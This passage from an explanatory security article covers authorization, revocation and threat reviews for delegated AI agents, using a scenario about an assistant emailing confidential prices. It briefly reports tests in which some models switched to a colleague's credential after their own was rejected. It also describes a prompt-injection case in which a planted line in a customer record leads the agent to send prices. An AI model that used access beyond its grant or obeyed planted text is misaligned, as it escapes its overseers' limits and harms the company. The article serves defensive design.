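Bucci and colleagues see this gap as the central weakness of delegated authority. They compare it to a software bug called time-of-check to time-of-use, in which a program checks something and then relies on the result after the facts have changed. For example, a program might confirm that a user is allowed to open a file, but the user swaps in a different file before the program opens it. The gap in this kind of bug usually lasts a fraction of a second, while Dana's lasted for days.

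Their threat model for the Decentralized Identity Foundation is an editor's draft, so its terms and proposals may still change. Friday's email is an example of the draft's "ghost execution", in which a credential remains valid after its purpose has ended. Limits on the agent's authority also apply to a "shadow delegate", an unapproved tool or sub-agent, even if the company doesn't know it exists.

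Bucci and colleagues argue that a grant should end when the reason for it ends, whatever its expiry date. An expiry date limits how long a forgotten grant can do damage, but it is only an estimate of when the reason will end.

### Can the person still direct the agent?

The draft's most unusual proposal is to track "subject agency state", meaning whether the person behind a delegation can currently direct, confirm or withdraw it. The draft defines five states.

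| State | Typical signs | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | The person is reachable and behaving as usual | Follow current instructions and accept new ones |
| Temporarily unavailable | The person is asleep or travelling for a known period | Continue under earlier instructions |
| Impaired | The person is present but responding unusually | Do only what the person approved in advance for this state, and hold new instructions |
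| Unresponsive | Nobody has been able to reach the person for some time | Answer to a representative the person chose earlier |
| Permanently incapacitated | A qualified assessor has found lasting incapacity | Act under a legal instrument, such as a durable power of attorney, and follow the person's earlier wishes |

The idea draws on legal capacity, and it makes most sense for a personal agent. If an agent pays an elderly man's bills and he has a stroke, current systems will let it keep following his last instructions indefinitely. With the five states, control would pass to someone he had named.

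The states would not have helped Dana's employer. On Friday Dana was healthy and easy to reach, so her state was "normal". She was no longer responsible for those customers, but none of the signs in the table would show that. A company would need a separate signal from its staff records.

The "impaired" state also carries a risk, because software would infer it from how quickly and how often a person responds and could mistake a tired or distracted person for an impaired one. It would then hold that person's new instructions, and the table makes no exception for an instruction to stop. A safer rule would accept "stop" from the person in any state. Bucci and colleagues leave open who should have the authority to decide which state a person is in, and note that no current authorization framework specifies how to determine that state or communicate it.

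### Tokens for a single task

OpenAI recommends creating a token for each task and exchanging it for narrower, short-lived credentials as the work proceeds. This uses token exchange to limit what the agent can do, as well as to record who is acting. For Dana's request, it could work like this:

1. On Monday, the company's authorization server creates a task token for the renewal follow-ups. It identifies Dana and the assistant, and lists the 40 customers whose renewals are due.
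2. To look up a customer, the harness exchanges the task token for one that can read only that customer's record.
3. To send an email, the harness gets a token that can send one message to that customer.
4. If the harness asks for a token to email someone who isn't on the list, the server refuses.

A thief who copied the token from step 3 could send at most one email, to one customer. A planted instruction to forward the customer database to an outside address would fail at step 4. The harness must get each new token from the server, so the company can also stop the work by refusing the next exchange. South notes a drawback of this central control, which is that every request to the server adds some delay.

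The arrangement would not have stopped Friday's email if the recipient was one of the 40 customers, because the token limits who receives a message and the problem was what the message contained. Surapani and colleagues point out that ordinary OAuth scopes don't even cover recipients. An extension called Rich Authorization Requests can carry those details, but something still has to turn Dana's sentence into a list of customers. If a model does that after reading a planted instruction, the request may cover more customers than Dana meant.

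The limits also have to stay attached to the request they were meant for. Bucci and colleagues describe a system that signed the permissions and the request as separate documents. An attacker paired a valid set of permissions with a different request. The system's developers fixed this by covering both with one signature.

### Why renewing a token doesn't renew the task

In an example from Bucci and colleagues, with almost the same hours as Dana's, someone sets up a job at 9 AM and the software refreshes its token at 3 AM. The refresh does not authorise the job again.

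When Dana's assistant presents its refresh token on Friday at 3:00, the authorization server checks that the token is genuine, that it belongs to this assistant and that nobody has withdrawn the permission. It does not check whether the customers still need a follow-up or whether Dana should be the one to send it, so the result would be the same even if all the customers had signed their renewals on Tuesday.

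Short-lived access tokens therefore do little to end a task if the harness can keep renewing them. The company also needs to give the delegation itself an end date that renewals can't extend. If Dana's delegation had run until Wednesday evening, the server would have refused Friday's renewal and the email would not have gone out.

The right expiry date is often hard to choose. Surapani and colleagues use the term "authorization decay" for authority that was valid when granted but becomes stale as work continues. A token may outlast its task, or it may expire halfway through and force the agent to request another. South gives the example of an agent that sets up a new employee's equipment, accounts and benefits over several days or weeks. A one-day limit would interrupt this job repeatedly, while a three-month limit could leave the agent with access long after the employee had settled in.

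A limit on the number of actions can work better than an expiry date, because an agent can do a lot of damage in a short time. South suggests giving credentials a fixed number of operations to bound the possible harm even if revocation is slow. Dana's assistant could have permission to send 40 emails, one for each customer. It couldn't email the whole customer database, but any of the 40 emails could still include the confidential prices.

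### Re-delegation that can only narrow authority

If the assistant passes work to a sub-agent, the sub-agent should receive no more authority than the assistant has. Security engineers call this narrowing "attenuation". If *A*<sub>0</sub> is the set of actions Dana delegated and *A*<sub>i</sub> is the set passed to the *i*-th agent in the chain, the rule is:

*A*<sub>0</sub> ⊇ *A*<sub>1</sub> ⊇ *A*<sub>2</sub> ⊇ … ⊇ *A*<sub>n</sub>

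Suppose the assistant is allowed to email 40 customers until Wednesday evening. It could let the email-writer sub-agent contact five of them until noon on Tuesday, but it couldn't add a 41st customer or extend the deadline to Thursday.

Bucci and colleagues warn that banning re-delegation altogether leads agents to share credentials, which gives the sub-agent all of the assistant's access and hides which of them acted.

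There are two main ways to enforce narrowing. With token exchange, the authorization server issues each narrower token, so it has a record of every link in the chain and can revoke any of them. With formats such as Macaroons and Biscuits, the agent adds restrictions to a token itself, without contacting the server. This is faster and works even when the server is down, but the server may have no record of the narrower tokens. South describes revocation in such systems as "largely unsolved", because there is no clear way to send a revocation down a chain of tokens that agents have already passed on.

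*AAuth Protocol* (Hardt, 2026), a proposed system for authorising agents, does not adopt the narrowing rule, so a later service's authority need not be a subset of the earlier one's. Hardt gives the example of a flight-booking service that asks a payment processor to charge a card. The traveller could not give the processor that order directly, so applying the rule strictly would block an ordinary purchase.

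Bucci and colleagues list the lack of narrowing as a significant limitation of AAuth, but their own rule allows the booking service to use its contract with the processor. The rule lets an agent combine the authority it receives with permissions it already holds, and forbids only passing on authority that the agent doesn't have. It is therefore compatible with ordinary commerce, but narrowing can't limit the total effect of a chain in which each participant adds its own permissions.

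### A fresh check before consequential actions

The most direct way to catch changes between Monday and Friday is to check the agent's authority again on Friday. Bucci and colleagues want services to evaluate authority when an agent acts, using current information. Before releasing the email, a gateway could check whether the delegation is still active, whether the message contains confidential prices, and whether Dana still manages this customer, a check that alone would have stopped the email.

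Where a company puts the check affects what it can catch. Surapani and colleagues compare six positions between the model and the final service. A check close to the model can use Dana's request and the assistant's earlier steps, but the assistant may be able to bypass it by calling a tool some other way. A check at the email service is much harder to avoid, but that service may have no information about the renewals. Surapani and colleagues recommend combining several positions, which is sensible for payments and confidential data but probably excessive for reading a public web page.

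A fresh check can give the wrong result if the records it uses are out of date. If the personnel department didn't record Dana's move until the following Monday, the gateway would still have found her listed as the account manager on Friday. An action can also go through before a change takes effect. If an administrator withdraws the delegation at the same moment the assistant sends a message, either one may reach the email service first, and no design can remove this race entirely.

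### Revocation signals between services

A service can receive a notice when something changes instead of checking every action. In September 2025, the OpenID Foundation (2025) approved final versions of three standards for sharing security events. One, the Shared Signals Framework, delivers security messages between systems. Another, the Continuous Access Evaluation Profile (CAEP), defines what some of those messages mean.

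Cappalli and Tulshibagwale (2025), in *OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0*, set out eight types of event. One reports that a session has been revoked, and another that information in a token has changed. The others cover new or changed credentials, the strength of a login, whether a device meets company policy, sessions starting, sessions in use and changes in risk. When Dana changed jobs, the company's login server could have sent the email service a message like this, with the standard's field names and made-up values:

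| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Event type | token-claims-change |
| sub_id | The token issued for Dana's assistant |
| claims | role: product-manager |
| initiating_entity | policy |
| reason_admin | Employee changed department |
| event_timestamp | Wednesday, 11:00 |

The email service would receive notice of the move within moments, without having to contact the login server for each message. It would still need a rule for responding to that notice. Product managers send email too, so a service that checked only the new role might reasonably leave the assistant's access in place.

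None of the eight events means that a task has ended. The company could send "session revoked" when the renewals are finished, but that would also stop work on Tuesday's price list if the assistant were using the same session for it. Bucci and colleagues think that CAEP could carry information about tasks but lacks a standard source for it. The signals also reach only services that have agreed to receive them, which leaves out many of the outside websites an agent might use.

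### Giving the task its own record

AAuth tries to supply that source. It can represent a task as a "mission", a description in ordinary language that the agent proposes and a "person server" approves. The person server acts for the user and can ask them before it approves anything. For Dana's renewals, a mission could go like this:

1. The assistant proposes: "Email the 40 customers whose renewals are due this month. Do not quote prices."
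2. The person server shows this to Dana, who can ask questions or change the wording.
3. Dana approves. The server fixes the text and calculates its hash, which then appears in the tokens for this mission. Nobody can later swap in a different description without changing the hash.
4. When the assistant asks for another token, the server compares the request with the mission and with what the assistant has done so far.
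5. The assistant proposes that the mission is complete, with a summary of its work. The mission ends if Dana accepts.

A mission is either active or terminated, and a terminated mission can never restart. It can also end when it expires, the user or an administrator withdraws it, or another mission replaces it. Terminating the mission comes closest to ending the task itself. If an administrator had terminated Dana's mission on Wednesday, the person server would have refused the assistant's next request for a token.

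A mission can still last too long in several ways. Missions are optional, and so are their expiry dates. Without a date, a mission runs until somebody completes or revokes it. An assistant can't declare its own work finished, which protects Dana from a false report. But if she ignores the completion message, the mission stays active. A company should therefore set an expiry date for every mission and treat the completion message as a way to end it sooner.

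The person server also runs its checks only when the assistant requests a token, not each time the assistant uses one. An AAuth token for a service can last up to an hour, and the assistant could send many emails in that time without contacting the person server. Nothing in the protocol enforces the list of tools that Dana approves, either. Missions shorten the time between a check and an action from days to an hour or less, and a service that needs a shorter limit must add its own checks.

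AAuth is an individual draft by Hardt, not a standard, and it leaves the details of how administrators view and end missions to a later document. In *Mission Architecture on AAuth*, McGuinness compares it with his own Mission-Bound OAuth, which would add a similar record to existing OAuth systems. He describes both as early-stage. Companies that need to limit agents now will mostly have to track tasks in their own gateways.

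### How long can an agent act after revocation?

Suppose the authorization server issues a one-hour token at 10:05, and an administrator revokes the grant at 10:10. The server will refuse to renew the token, but the email service checks only the expiry time, so it will accept the token until 11:05. In those 55 minutes, an agent that acts every 30 seconds can take 110 actions.

For a token issued at time *t*<sub>issue</sub> with lifetime *L*, and a revocation at *t*<sub>revoke</sub>, the remaining time is:

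max(0, *t*<sub>issue</sub> + *L* − *t*<sub>revoke</sub>)

A five-minute token issued at 10:05 expires at 10:10, just as the administrator revokes the grant, so the agent has no time left to act. But if the harness had renewed the token just before the revocation, the agent could have acted until almost 10:15. The table compares token expiry with some of the other controls, assuming the agent acts every 30 seconds.

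| Arrangement | Access ends | Time after revocation | Further actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-hour token, service checks only expiry | 11:05 | 55 minutes | 110 |
| Five-minute token, not renewed | 10:10 | None | 0 |
| Five-minute token, renewed just before 10:10 | Almost 10:15 | Almost 5 minutes | Up to 10 |
| One-hour token limited to 20 actions | 10:15 | 5 minutes | 10 |
| One-hour token, revocation signal arrives after a minute | 10:11 | 1 minute | 2 |
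| Service checks the grant before each action | 10:10 | None | 0 |

The agent with the 20-action limit has used ten actions by 10:10 and has ten left. The last row excludes any request the service had already accepted.

If revocations come at random moments, the average remaining time is half the token's lifetime. Shortening the lifetime from an hour to five minutes would cut that average from 30 minutes to two and a half, but the harness would need 96 tokens in an eight-hour day instead of eight.

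Short lifetimes help less with fast agents. An agent that acts ten times a second could take 3,000 actions in five minutes, so a company running such an agent would need to limit the number of actions or check each one beforehand. Lifetimes can also be much longer than an hour. Under AAuth, a service that accepts an agent's identity token directly cannot receive a revocation, and Hardt recommends a maximum lifetime of 24 hours for that token. In that time, even an agent that acts once every 30 seconds could take up to 2,880 actions.

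### Stopping the agent and revoking its authority

OpenAI's August 2026 guide treats stopping an agent and revoking its authority as separate operations, because stopping the agent leaves its authority in place and revoking that authority leaves the agent running.

Suppose that at 10:10 the administrator shuts down the assistant's harness and does nothing else. The sub-agent email-writer may be running on another machine with its own token, in which case it can keep sending messages. A scheduler may start the assistant again at 11:00 with its old credentials. Anyone who has stolen a token can also keep using it, because the token works without the harness.

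If the administrator only revokes the assistant's tokens, some of its work may continue. If the assistant has already submitted 200 messages to the email service, the service may still send them. A script that edits files on the same computer needs no token and keeps running. The assistant may also look for another way to get access when a service rejects its token. In Lim and Neo's tests, some models switched to a colleague's credential after a service rejected their own.

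The safest approach is to do both at almost the same time and then check that they worked. OpenAI advises revoking the narrowest authority that covers the problem, so the company can end the renewal job without shutting down every agent Dana uses. It also recommends practising before giving agents broad autonomy. A drill would show whether the people on duty can find email-writer.

Revocation systems don't always report whether a revocation took effect everywhere. AAuth goes further than most, because its response can show whether a service doesn't support revocation or failed to respond. If the service doesn't support revocation, the administrator has to wait for the token to expire or block the agent some other way. If it failed to respond, trying again may work.

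An agent that has lost its tokens may still have an account and be able to ask for new ones. South therefore distinguishes revocation from de-provisioning, which permanently removes the agent's identity and its access from every connected system. De-provisioning suits a compromised agent but would be too drastic on Wednesday, when the company might only want to pause the assistant until Dana's successor takes over. Surapani and colleagues include a "suspended" state for this, and a "retired" state that keeps the agent's records after its access ends. If the company deleted everything at once, it could destroy the evidence it needs to investigate Friday's email.

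### What do these controls cost?

Ending a delegation partway through can be worse than finishing the work or never starting it. If the company cuts off the assistant after it has sent 23 of 40 renewal emails, somebody has to work out which customers are still waiting. If nobody does, some customers may miss their renewals and others may hear from the company twice. Agents that may lose access at any time need to keep a record of their progress so that a person can take over.

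Short tokens and fresh checks also make every agent depend on the authorization service. Suppose the service goes down for ten minutes and agents' renewal times are spread evenly. With one-hour tokens that agents renew only at expiry, about one agent in six would lose access during the outage. With five-minute tokens, all of them would lose access before it ended, and if services check the grant before every action, all of them would stop immediately.

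If a company lets agents continue when a check can't be completed, an attacker could get around the check by disrupting the service that runs it. Bucci and colleagues recommend refusing by default, with deliberately justified exceptions for cases such as emergency access or safety-critical systems. That seems right for Dana's emails, which can wait ten minutes, but an agent that monitors hospital equipment might need to keep running when a check can't be completed.

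Approval requests are probably the easiest control to overuse. South describes an advertising agent that turns one instruction into hundreds of changes to bids and budgets within seconds. No one could review each of them properly. Surapani and colleagues warn that too many requests lead people to choose options such as "remember my approval", which create the broad, lasting grants the requests were meant to prevent. OpenAI adds that controls which obstruct ordinary work can push people towards less closely governed tools.

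If Dana had to approve each lookup and each email for 40 customers, she would face 80 requests. She would be more likely to read two requests, one for the list of customers and the standard message, and another if the assistant wanted to send something different, such as a price. Surapani and colleagues suggest that a request should show the action, its details and the sources that influenced it, and let the person approve, refuse, narrow or edit the action. A request on Friday that showed the planted line in the customer's record would have given a reviewer a good chance of catching the problem.

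South recommends Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication, a standard that lets software send an approval request to a person's own device and continue other work while it waits. The assistant could write to the remaining customers while one email awaited approval. Dana had changed jobs by Friday, so the request should go to the new account manager. If nobody answers, the email should stay unsent.

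## How do security reviews examine these risks?

A security review could have found both of Dana's problems before Friday. In a review, a team examines a system's design, looks for ways it could fail, and tests the controls. OWASP's *Agentic AI* (2025), a threat guide from a non-profit that publishes free security advice, reduces the work to four questions, which ask what the team is building, how it could fail, how the team will respond, and whether that response was good enough. For the renewal assistant, this means roughly five steps:

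1. Draw how data and authority reach the assistant and where they go next.
2. List the threats.
3. Choose a control for each threat that matters.
4. Test the controls on the running system.
5. Write down which changes will require another review.

The first step is to draw two diagrams. The data diagram shows text moving from a customer's support form to the customer's record, then to the model and out through the email tool. The authority diagram shows permission passing from Dana's employer to Dana, then to the assistant, its sub-agents and the email service. The customer is at the start of the data diagram but not in the authority diagram, which means that someone with no authority can influence an action that needs it. This mismatch should lead reviewers to the planted line in the support form.

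OpenAI suggests estimating an agent's "maximum completed effect", the most consequential thing it can do before someone else has to make a decision. Nobody approves the assistant's emails, so it could send confidential prices to every customer. If a person had to approve any email containing a price, the assistant could still read every record but couldn't send prices by itself. Reviewers can make this comparison before anyone builds the approval step.

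### Where repudiation appears in the main guides

OWASP lists 17 threats to agents, including T8, "Repudiation & Untraceability". T8 covers actions that nobody can trace because of poor logging or opaque decisions. OWASP gives three general examples. In the first, an attacker manipulates a financial system's records so that some transactions are missing. In the second, an attacker makes a security agent act in ways that leave little trace. In the third, logging failures leave a regulated company unable to show whether it followed the rules.

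In all three cases, the log is missing something. The email provider's log for Friday may be complete, though, so reviewers who looked only for T8 could pass it. Dana's problem is closer to T9, identity spoofing, which includes attackers who act under another user's identity and leave that user to take the blame. OWASP also analyzes an office assistant much like Dana's, with access to email and customer records. If an attacker uses the assistant to corrupt those records under the user's identity, OWASP classifies the attack as T9. Reviewers therefore need both entries, and they must also consider that Dana's loosely worded request could have caused Friday's email without any attacker.

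One of OWASP's suggested controls for T8 is to flag decisions in which someone first refuses an action and later approves it under suspicious conditions. This might catch the case in which a filter blocks the price list as an attachment and Dana then approves an email with the same prices pasted into the text.

AIVSS, a separate OWASP project that scores the severity of weaknesses in agents, defines untraceability in a way that fits Dana's case better. Its definition covers failure to determine "the sequence of events, identities, and authorizations" behind an action. In one of its examples, attackers use a departed contractor's OAuth token, which still works, to add a backdoor to some software, and the logs show only generic bot names that don't identify anyone.

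AIVSS starts from CVSS, a standard severity score for ordinary software flaws. Its worked example is a coding mistake that leaves gaps in the logs of several agents, which scores 5.3 out of 10. Reviewers then rate ten features of the system, such as autonomy and access to tools, at 0, 0.5 or 1. The ratings in the example add up to 6.5, and a factor of 0.97 reflects how well developed the known attacks are:

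5.3 + (10 − 5.3) × 6.5/10 × 0.97 ≈ 8.3

The resulting score counts as "high". Changing one rating by half a point moves the score by about 0.23, so reviewers who disagree about several features could reach noticeably different scores. The persistence rating depends on whether the agent keeps its memory between sessions, so an assistant with a 90-day refresh token could get the same rating as one whose access ends after an hour.

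When AIVSS surveyed its contributors in December 2025, untraceability ranked among the less severe risks. OWASP suggests that this is because untraceability worsens other failures instead of starting them. The ranking may be sensible for a company deciding what to fix first, but untraceability still matters to an employee who can't prove that they didn't send an email.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre wrote its guidance with agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. They discuss the problem under "accountability risks" and warn that agents may create sub-agents or follow long delegation chains that operators can't see. They also say an agent's logs can be so large and repetitive that investigators struggle to find anything useful. Their advice includes giving every agent its own identity, keeping one audit log for all exchanges between agents, and preventing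 agents from writing to the logs.

The agencies also recommend mutual TLS "to ensure non-repudiation". With mutual TLS, two programs prove their identities to each other when they connect. This doesn't provide non-repudiation by itself. Both programs then hold the same session keys, so a saved copy of their traffic can't prove to an outsider which of them wrote a message. Mutual TLS also identifies only the assistant's software, but Dana's employer needs to know whose request the software was following.

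Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model*, which covers a set of tools for enforcing policies on agents, includes repudiation in its STRIDE table and describes the risk as "a user or agent denies having taken a high-risk action". Microsoft's remedies include an audit trail that nobody can alter, tools for replaying events, and records of approvals. Reviewers would still have to check that the trail distinguishes the user from the agent, because a tamper-proof log containing only the user's name would not show which of them acted.

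OpenAI has no separate entry for repudiation. It lists tampering with controls and audit records as one kind of failure, and tells reviewers to check that actions are attributable. Its four questions about any request for access are more useful here:

- Who or what is acting?
- On whose behalf is it acting?
- For what purpose, and within what bounds?
- How can another system verify and audit the answers?

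On Friday, the email service could supply Dana's name for the second question and an application's name as part of the answer to the first, but nothing for the other two. OpenAI's minimum log would supply much of the missing information because it includes the person who started the work, the agent, the task, the action and its destination, any approvals, and the result. The task field would distinguish Monday's renewals from Tuesday's price list, provided the harness fills it in correctly. Of these guides, OpenAI's is probably the best starting point for testing attribution.

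### Repudiation has no entry in the Top 10

Many teams will start from a shorter list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which OWASP (2025) released in December 2025 and credited hundreds of experts with shaping. Repudiation is not among its ten risks, which are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain weaknesses, unexpected code execution, memory poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust, and rogue agents.

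A table in AIVSS matches the Top 10 to AIVSS's own risks. It lists untraceability only as a secondary concern, under identity abuse (ASI03) and rogue agents (ASI10). PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's summary, describes ASI03 as covering agents that act in an "attribution gap" because they have no identity of their own, and agents that cache credentials which later sessions misuse. A team could therefore find both of Dana's problems under ASI03, but it would have to look for them in an entry about excessive privilege.

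The omission can affect audits too. AIUC-1 is a certification standard for AI agents that has about fifty requirements and uses outside auditors. In May 2026, OWASP published a guide that matches the Top 10 to those requirements. *Threat modeling agentic AI* (Schneider, 2026) lists the requirements that directly address each risk. It lists logging for four of the ten risks, but not for identity abuse.

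Schneider, a security consultant, also compared the guide with the July 2026 version of the standard. Logging each tool call is now a core requirement. Recording chains of delegation and giving each agent a verifiable identity are supplemental, so an auditor checks them only if the company includes them in the audit. A company could therefore be certified without being able to connect Friday's email to Monday's request. The standard doesn't require a kill switch.

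### Where do agents that outlive their task belong?

None of the guides gives this problem an entry of its own.

| Guide | Repudiation | Agents that outlive their task |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP threat list | T8, mainly missing or altered logs | Mostly T9, as theft of a long-lived identity |
| OWASP AIVSS | Untraceability, ninth of ten risks | An example under untraceability |
| Australian Cyber Security Centre | Accountability risks | Design risks, as permission checks that are out of date |
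| OpenAI | A check that actions are attributable | A step at the end of each task |
| Microsoft | A row in the STRIDE table | Runtime threats, and a risk the toolkit leaves open |

In OWASP's main example, an attacker finds an agent's long-lived token in badly configured cloud storage and uses it until somebody revokes or replaces it. OWASP recommends temporary credentials and repeated authentication during long sessions. Both would help Dana's employer, but reviewers who think only about theft could miss a token that its intended holder still has after its purpose has ended.

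The government agencies describe a closer match, the "stale 'allow' decision", in which software checks an agent's permissions once, at startup, and keeps relying on the result. In one of their examples, a company reviews a purchasing agent's broad permissions only when it first deploys the agent. An attacker later takes over one of the agent's tools and uses those permissions to change contracts and approve payments. The agencies recommend credentials that expire when the job is complete. They also want companies to forbid agents from delegating without approval unless the delegation has "explicit expiry timers and recorded grant chains".

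OpenAI treats the end of a task as a separate checkpoint, when the company should withdraw temporary authority and review any lasting effects. The company could then check whether the assistant had created the forwarding rule in Dana's mailbox. But this checkpoint depends on someone noticing that the task has ended, which nobody did on Wednesday.

Microsoft's list of threats includes compromised agents that persist and long sessions that escape their isolation. Microsoft also acknowledges that its toolkit doesn't observe or revoke the credentials an agent holds across tasks within a session. A company could therefore install the toolkit, address every row of the STRIDE table and still leave old permissions in place.

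### Does STRIDE still work for agents?

OpenAI thinks familiar frameworks, including STRIDE, still work if reviewers treat the agent as an actor within the company as well as software that calls a model. Schneider argues that STRIDE alone gives incomplete results. A typical STRIDE review examines each part of a system separately, but an attack on an agent can pass through several parts that are each working as designed. Schneider's example is EchoLeak, in which an email led Copilot to leak data it had permission to read.

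Here is a part-by-part review of Dana's assistant, with one typical question for each part.

| Part | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Customer database | Does it check credentials and log every read? | Pass |
| Model | Can only administrators edit its standing instructions? | Pass |
| Email tool | Does its token allow it to send mail and nothing else? | Pass |
| Email service | Does it check the token and log every message? | Pass |

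All four parts pass, and the assistant can still email the prices on Friday. This supports Schneider's complaint about reviewing parts in isolation.

OpenAI suggests adding the assistant to the drawing as an actor beside Dana. Reviewers who then ask the repudiation question about both of them find the first problem almost immediately, because if Dana denies sending an email, the log can't show which of them decided to send it. OpenAI also tells reviewers to trace the path from untrusted text to a consequential action. Here, that would take them from the support form to the email tool and catch the planted line, but this step isn't one of STRIDE's six categories.

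OpenAI and Schneider disagree less than they first seem to. Schneider presents the method as an addition to traditional threat modelling, accepts that STRIDE works on EchoLeak if reviewers apply it to the whole attack path, and advises treating every agent as an actor. In practice, they differ mainly in where to begin. OpenAI finds it easier to model separate components first and combine the results later, while Schneider starts from a complete attack and follows it through the system. Starting from the attack seems better for Dana's assistant because none of the parts is faulty by itself. Both have a commercial interest in this debate. OpenAI sells agents and benefits if companies believe their existing methods can handle them, and Schneider sells reviews of the kind the article recommends.

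The other guides take intermediate positions. OWASP says that methods such as STRIDE need expanding for AI and points to MAESTRO, a framework that divides an agent system into seven layers. The government agencies want companies to manage agents within their existing security frameworks, but they also call analyzing components separately "insufficient".

Reviewers can't reliably find the second problem with either approach. The nearest STRIDE category is elevation of privilege, but on Friday the assistant had exactly the powers Dana had given it. Schneider asks reviewers to write each threat as a short story about someone who wants something, such as "As a malicious customer, I want the assistant to send me the price list, so that I can negotiate a discount." He considers a story without such a person "usually not a threat, just a worry". Nobody wanted the assistant to keep working after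 Wednesday, so the problem doesn't fit this format. It also doesn't fit either of Schneider's two kinds of dangerous agent, one that goes rogue and one that an attacker hijacks.

Reviewers can fill this gap by drawing the authority path for several dates. On Monday, the company trusts Dana with these customers and Dana trusts the assistant. By Wednesday afternoon, the company no longer trusts Dana with them but Dana still trusts the assistant, and the same is true on Friday. The government agencies recommend STPA-Sec, which examines how the parts of a system control each other. It suits this problem because the method it builds on, STPA, includes asking whether an action comes too late or continues for too long.

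### A review of Dana's assistant

The table turns these ideas into eight checks. Reviewers should use test customers and fake prices, so that a failed check does no harm.

| Question | Evidence to demand | Test | Failing result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. What is each grant for? | A list of grants with the owner, purpose, tools and end date | Pick a working token and ask its owner which job it serves | Nobody knows, or one token serves several jobs that the logs can't separate |
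| 2. Can the logs tell Dana from the assistant? | Sample entries for both | Have each send five emails and ask someone who wasn't watching to sort the entries | The person can't sort them reliably |
| 3. Can reviewers trace an action to its principal? | The email, gateway and session logs | Trace one email from last month, using only the records | The trail ends at an account or an application |
| 4. Can a customer's text make the assistant send prices? | The control between the customer record and the outgoing email | Plant instructions in test records, then call the email tool directly with a fake price list | The prices leave the company |
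| 5. Can the assistant alter the evidence? | A list of everyone and everything that can write to the logs | Use the assistant's credentials to try to edit and delete an entry | The change succeeds, or the attempt leaves no trace |
| 6. Does a job change end the grant? | The link between staff records and the assistant's access | Move a test employee to another department and leave their assistant running | The assistant emails a customer after the move |
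| 7. How soon does activity stop after revocation? | The company's time limit and a list of sub-agents and schedules | Revoke a grant while the assistant is working | Any action after the limit, or no way to tell |
| 8. What happens if the policy is missing? | The policy now in force | Start a test copy of the gateway without its policy file | The assistant's actions go through |

As it was set up on Friday, the assistant would fail at least checks 1, 3 and 6. One token served both of Dana's jobs, no record connected the email to either request, and nothing happened to the token when she moved. Whether the assistant passes check 2 depends on how it reaches her mailbox. The log shows the application's name if the assistant uses its own token, but not if it uses Dana's signed-in browser.

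For the fourth check, planted instructions alone are a weak test. If reviewers plant them in 20 records and the model follows none of the instructions, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 14%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The government agencies also warn that models may behave differently during evaluations. The test therefore includes calling the email tool directly, as though the model had already followed the customer's instructions. If a control outside the model then stops the message, the company has protection that doesn't depend on how the model responds.

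The eighth check comes from a weakness that Microsoft describes in its own toolkit. If a company installs the toolkit but loads no policies, the toolkit allows every action by default. Developers could see the toolkit in the code and believe it was protecting them. Microsoft recommends a strict mode that blocks any action the policy doesn't explicitly allow.

### The tracing drill

For the third check, reviewers should start with an email as the customer received it, since a real dispute would begin with a complaint from outside. The person tracing the email gets the logs and a time limit, but can't ask Dana or the assistant what happened. They have to identify the account, the agent, the delegation, the person who gave the instruction and any approval.

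Here is how it might go with Friday's email:

1. The provider's log shows that the message came from Dana's account through an application called Renewal Assistant.
2. The harness's log has a matching call to the email tool at 3:00, with the full text of the message.
3. The session record shows that the assistant read the customer's record a minute earlier.
4. The record has no delegation identifier, and Dana had two jobs running at the time.

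The records end there, so the reviewers know that the assistant sent the email for Dana, but not whether it was working on the renewals or the price list. They should record this as a failure even if everyone in the room is fairly sure of the answer, because the company would need better evidence in a dispute. They should also note which field was missing so somebody can add it before the next drill.

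The drill needs some emails that Dana typed herself. If every email came from the assistant, a reviewer could answer "the assistant" each time and appear to have traced them all. With ten emails and no hint about how many came from each sender, a reviewer who guessed by coin toss would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of sorting them all correctly.

### The revocation drill

For the seventh check, reviewers set the assistant to send a numbered message to a test mailbox every 30 seconds. They have its sub-agent, email-writer, do the same with its own token. They also schedule another run for 11:00. At 10:10 an administrator revokes Dana's grant. Everyone else leaves the system alone and watches what the services still accept.

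The results could look like this, with made-up times:

| Source of activity | Last action a service accepted |
|---|---|
| Assistant, using a five-minute token | 10:13 |
| Sub-agent, using a one-hour token | 11:04 |
| Scheduled run at 11:00 | None, because the server refused to issue a token |
| Forwarding rule the assistant had created | Still working at noon |

The administrator's screen may have shown the grant as revoked at 10:10, but the sub-agent kept sending messages for another 54 minutes, as expected from the token lifetimes. The forwarding rule needed no token after the assistant created it. Reviewers who watched only the assistant's messages would have recorded a stopping time of three minutes. The drill should cover every source of activity and continue until the longest-lived token has expired and the time of the next scheduled run has passed.

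A real revocation also takes longer than it does in this drill, because someone first has to notice the problem and find the right grant. A second version could begin with a customer's complaint and give the people on duty no warning. The company can then time how long they take to identify the grant, revoke it, and see the last action.

The tracing drill should come first. If the log doesn't distinguish Dana's actions from the assistant's, the emails she sends after 10:10 will look as if the assistant sent them after its access was revoked. Reviewers can avoid this problem by numbering their test messages, but an investigator in a real incident wouldn't have numbered messages.

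### What should trigger another review?

OpenAI recommends reviewing an agent again when it gains new tools, data or autonomy, or starts running in a different place. AIVSS also recommends a review when a new model, agent or memory store is added, when a new attack is discovered, and every quarter or year. OWASP also tells reviewers to consider changes in combination, since two changes that are harmless separately can be dangerous together. For example, if the assistant gained access to the price list in March and permission to email outsiders in June, reviewers who looked only at the June change might not notice that the assistant could now email the prices to outsiders.

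Neither list includes a change in the person the agent works for. Dana's move on Wednesday didn't change the assistant's software, tools or permissions, so a company that followed both lists wouldn't have reviewed the assistant until the next scheduled date. When the personnel department records a job change, the company should therefore review every grant the employee has made.

A full review after every change would take a lot of work, and people would soon find ways to avoid it. Most changes affect only some of the eight checks.

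| Change | Checks to repeat |
|---|---|
| Dana changes jobs or leaves | 1, 6 and 7 |
| The assistant gains a tool, a sub-agent or more data | 1, 4 and 7 |
| A supplier updates one of the assistant's tools | 4 and 8 |
| The company changes the model or harness | 2, 3, 4 and 7 |
| The company changes its email service or log format | 2, 3 and 5 |
| An incident, or a failed drill | The failed check, then all eight |

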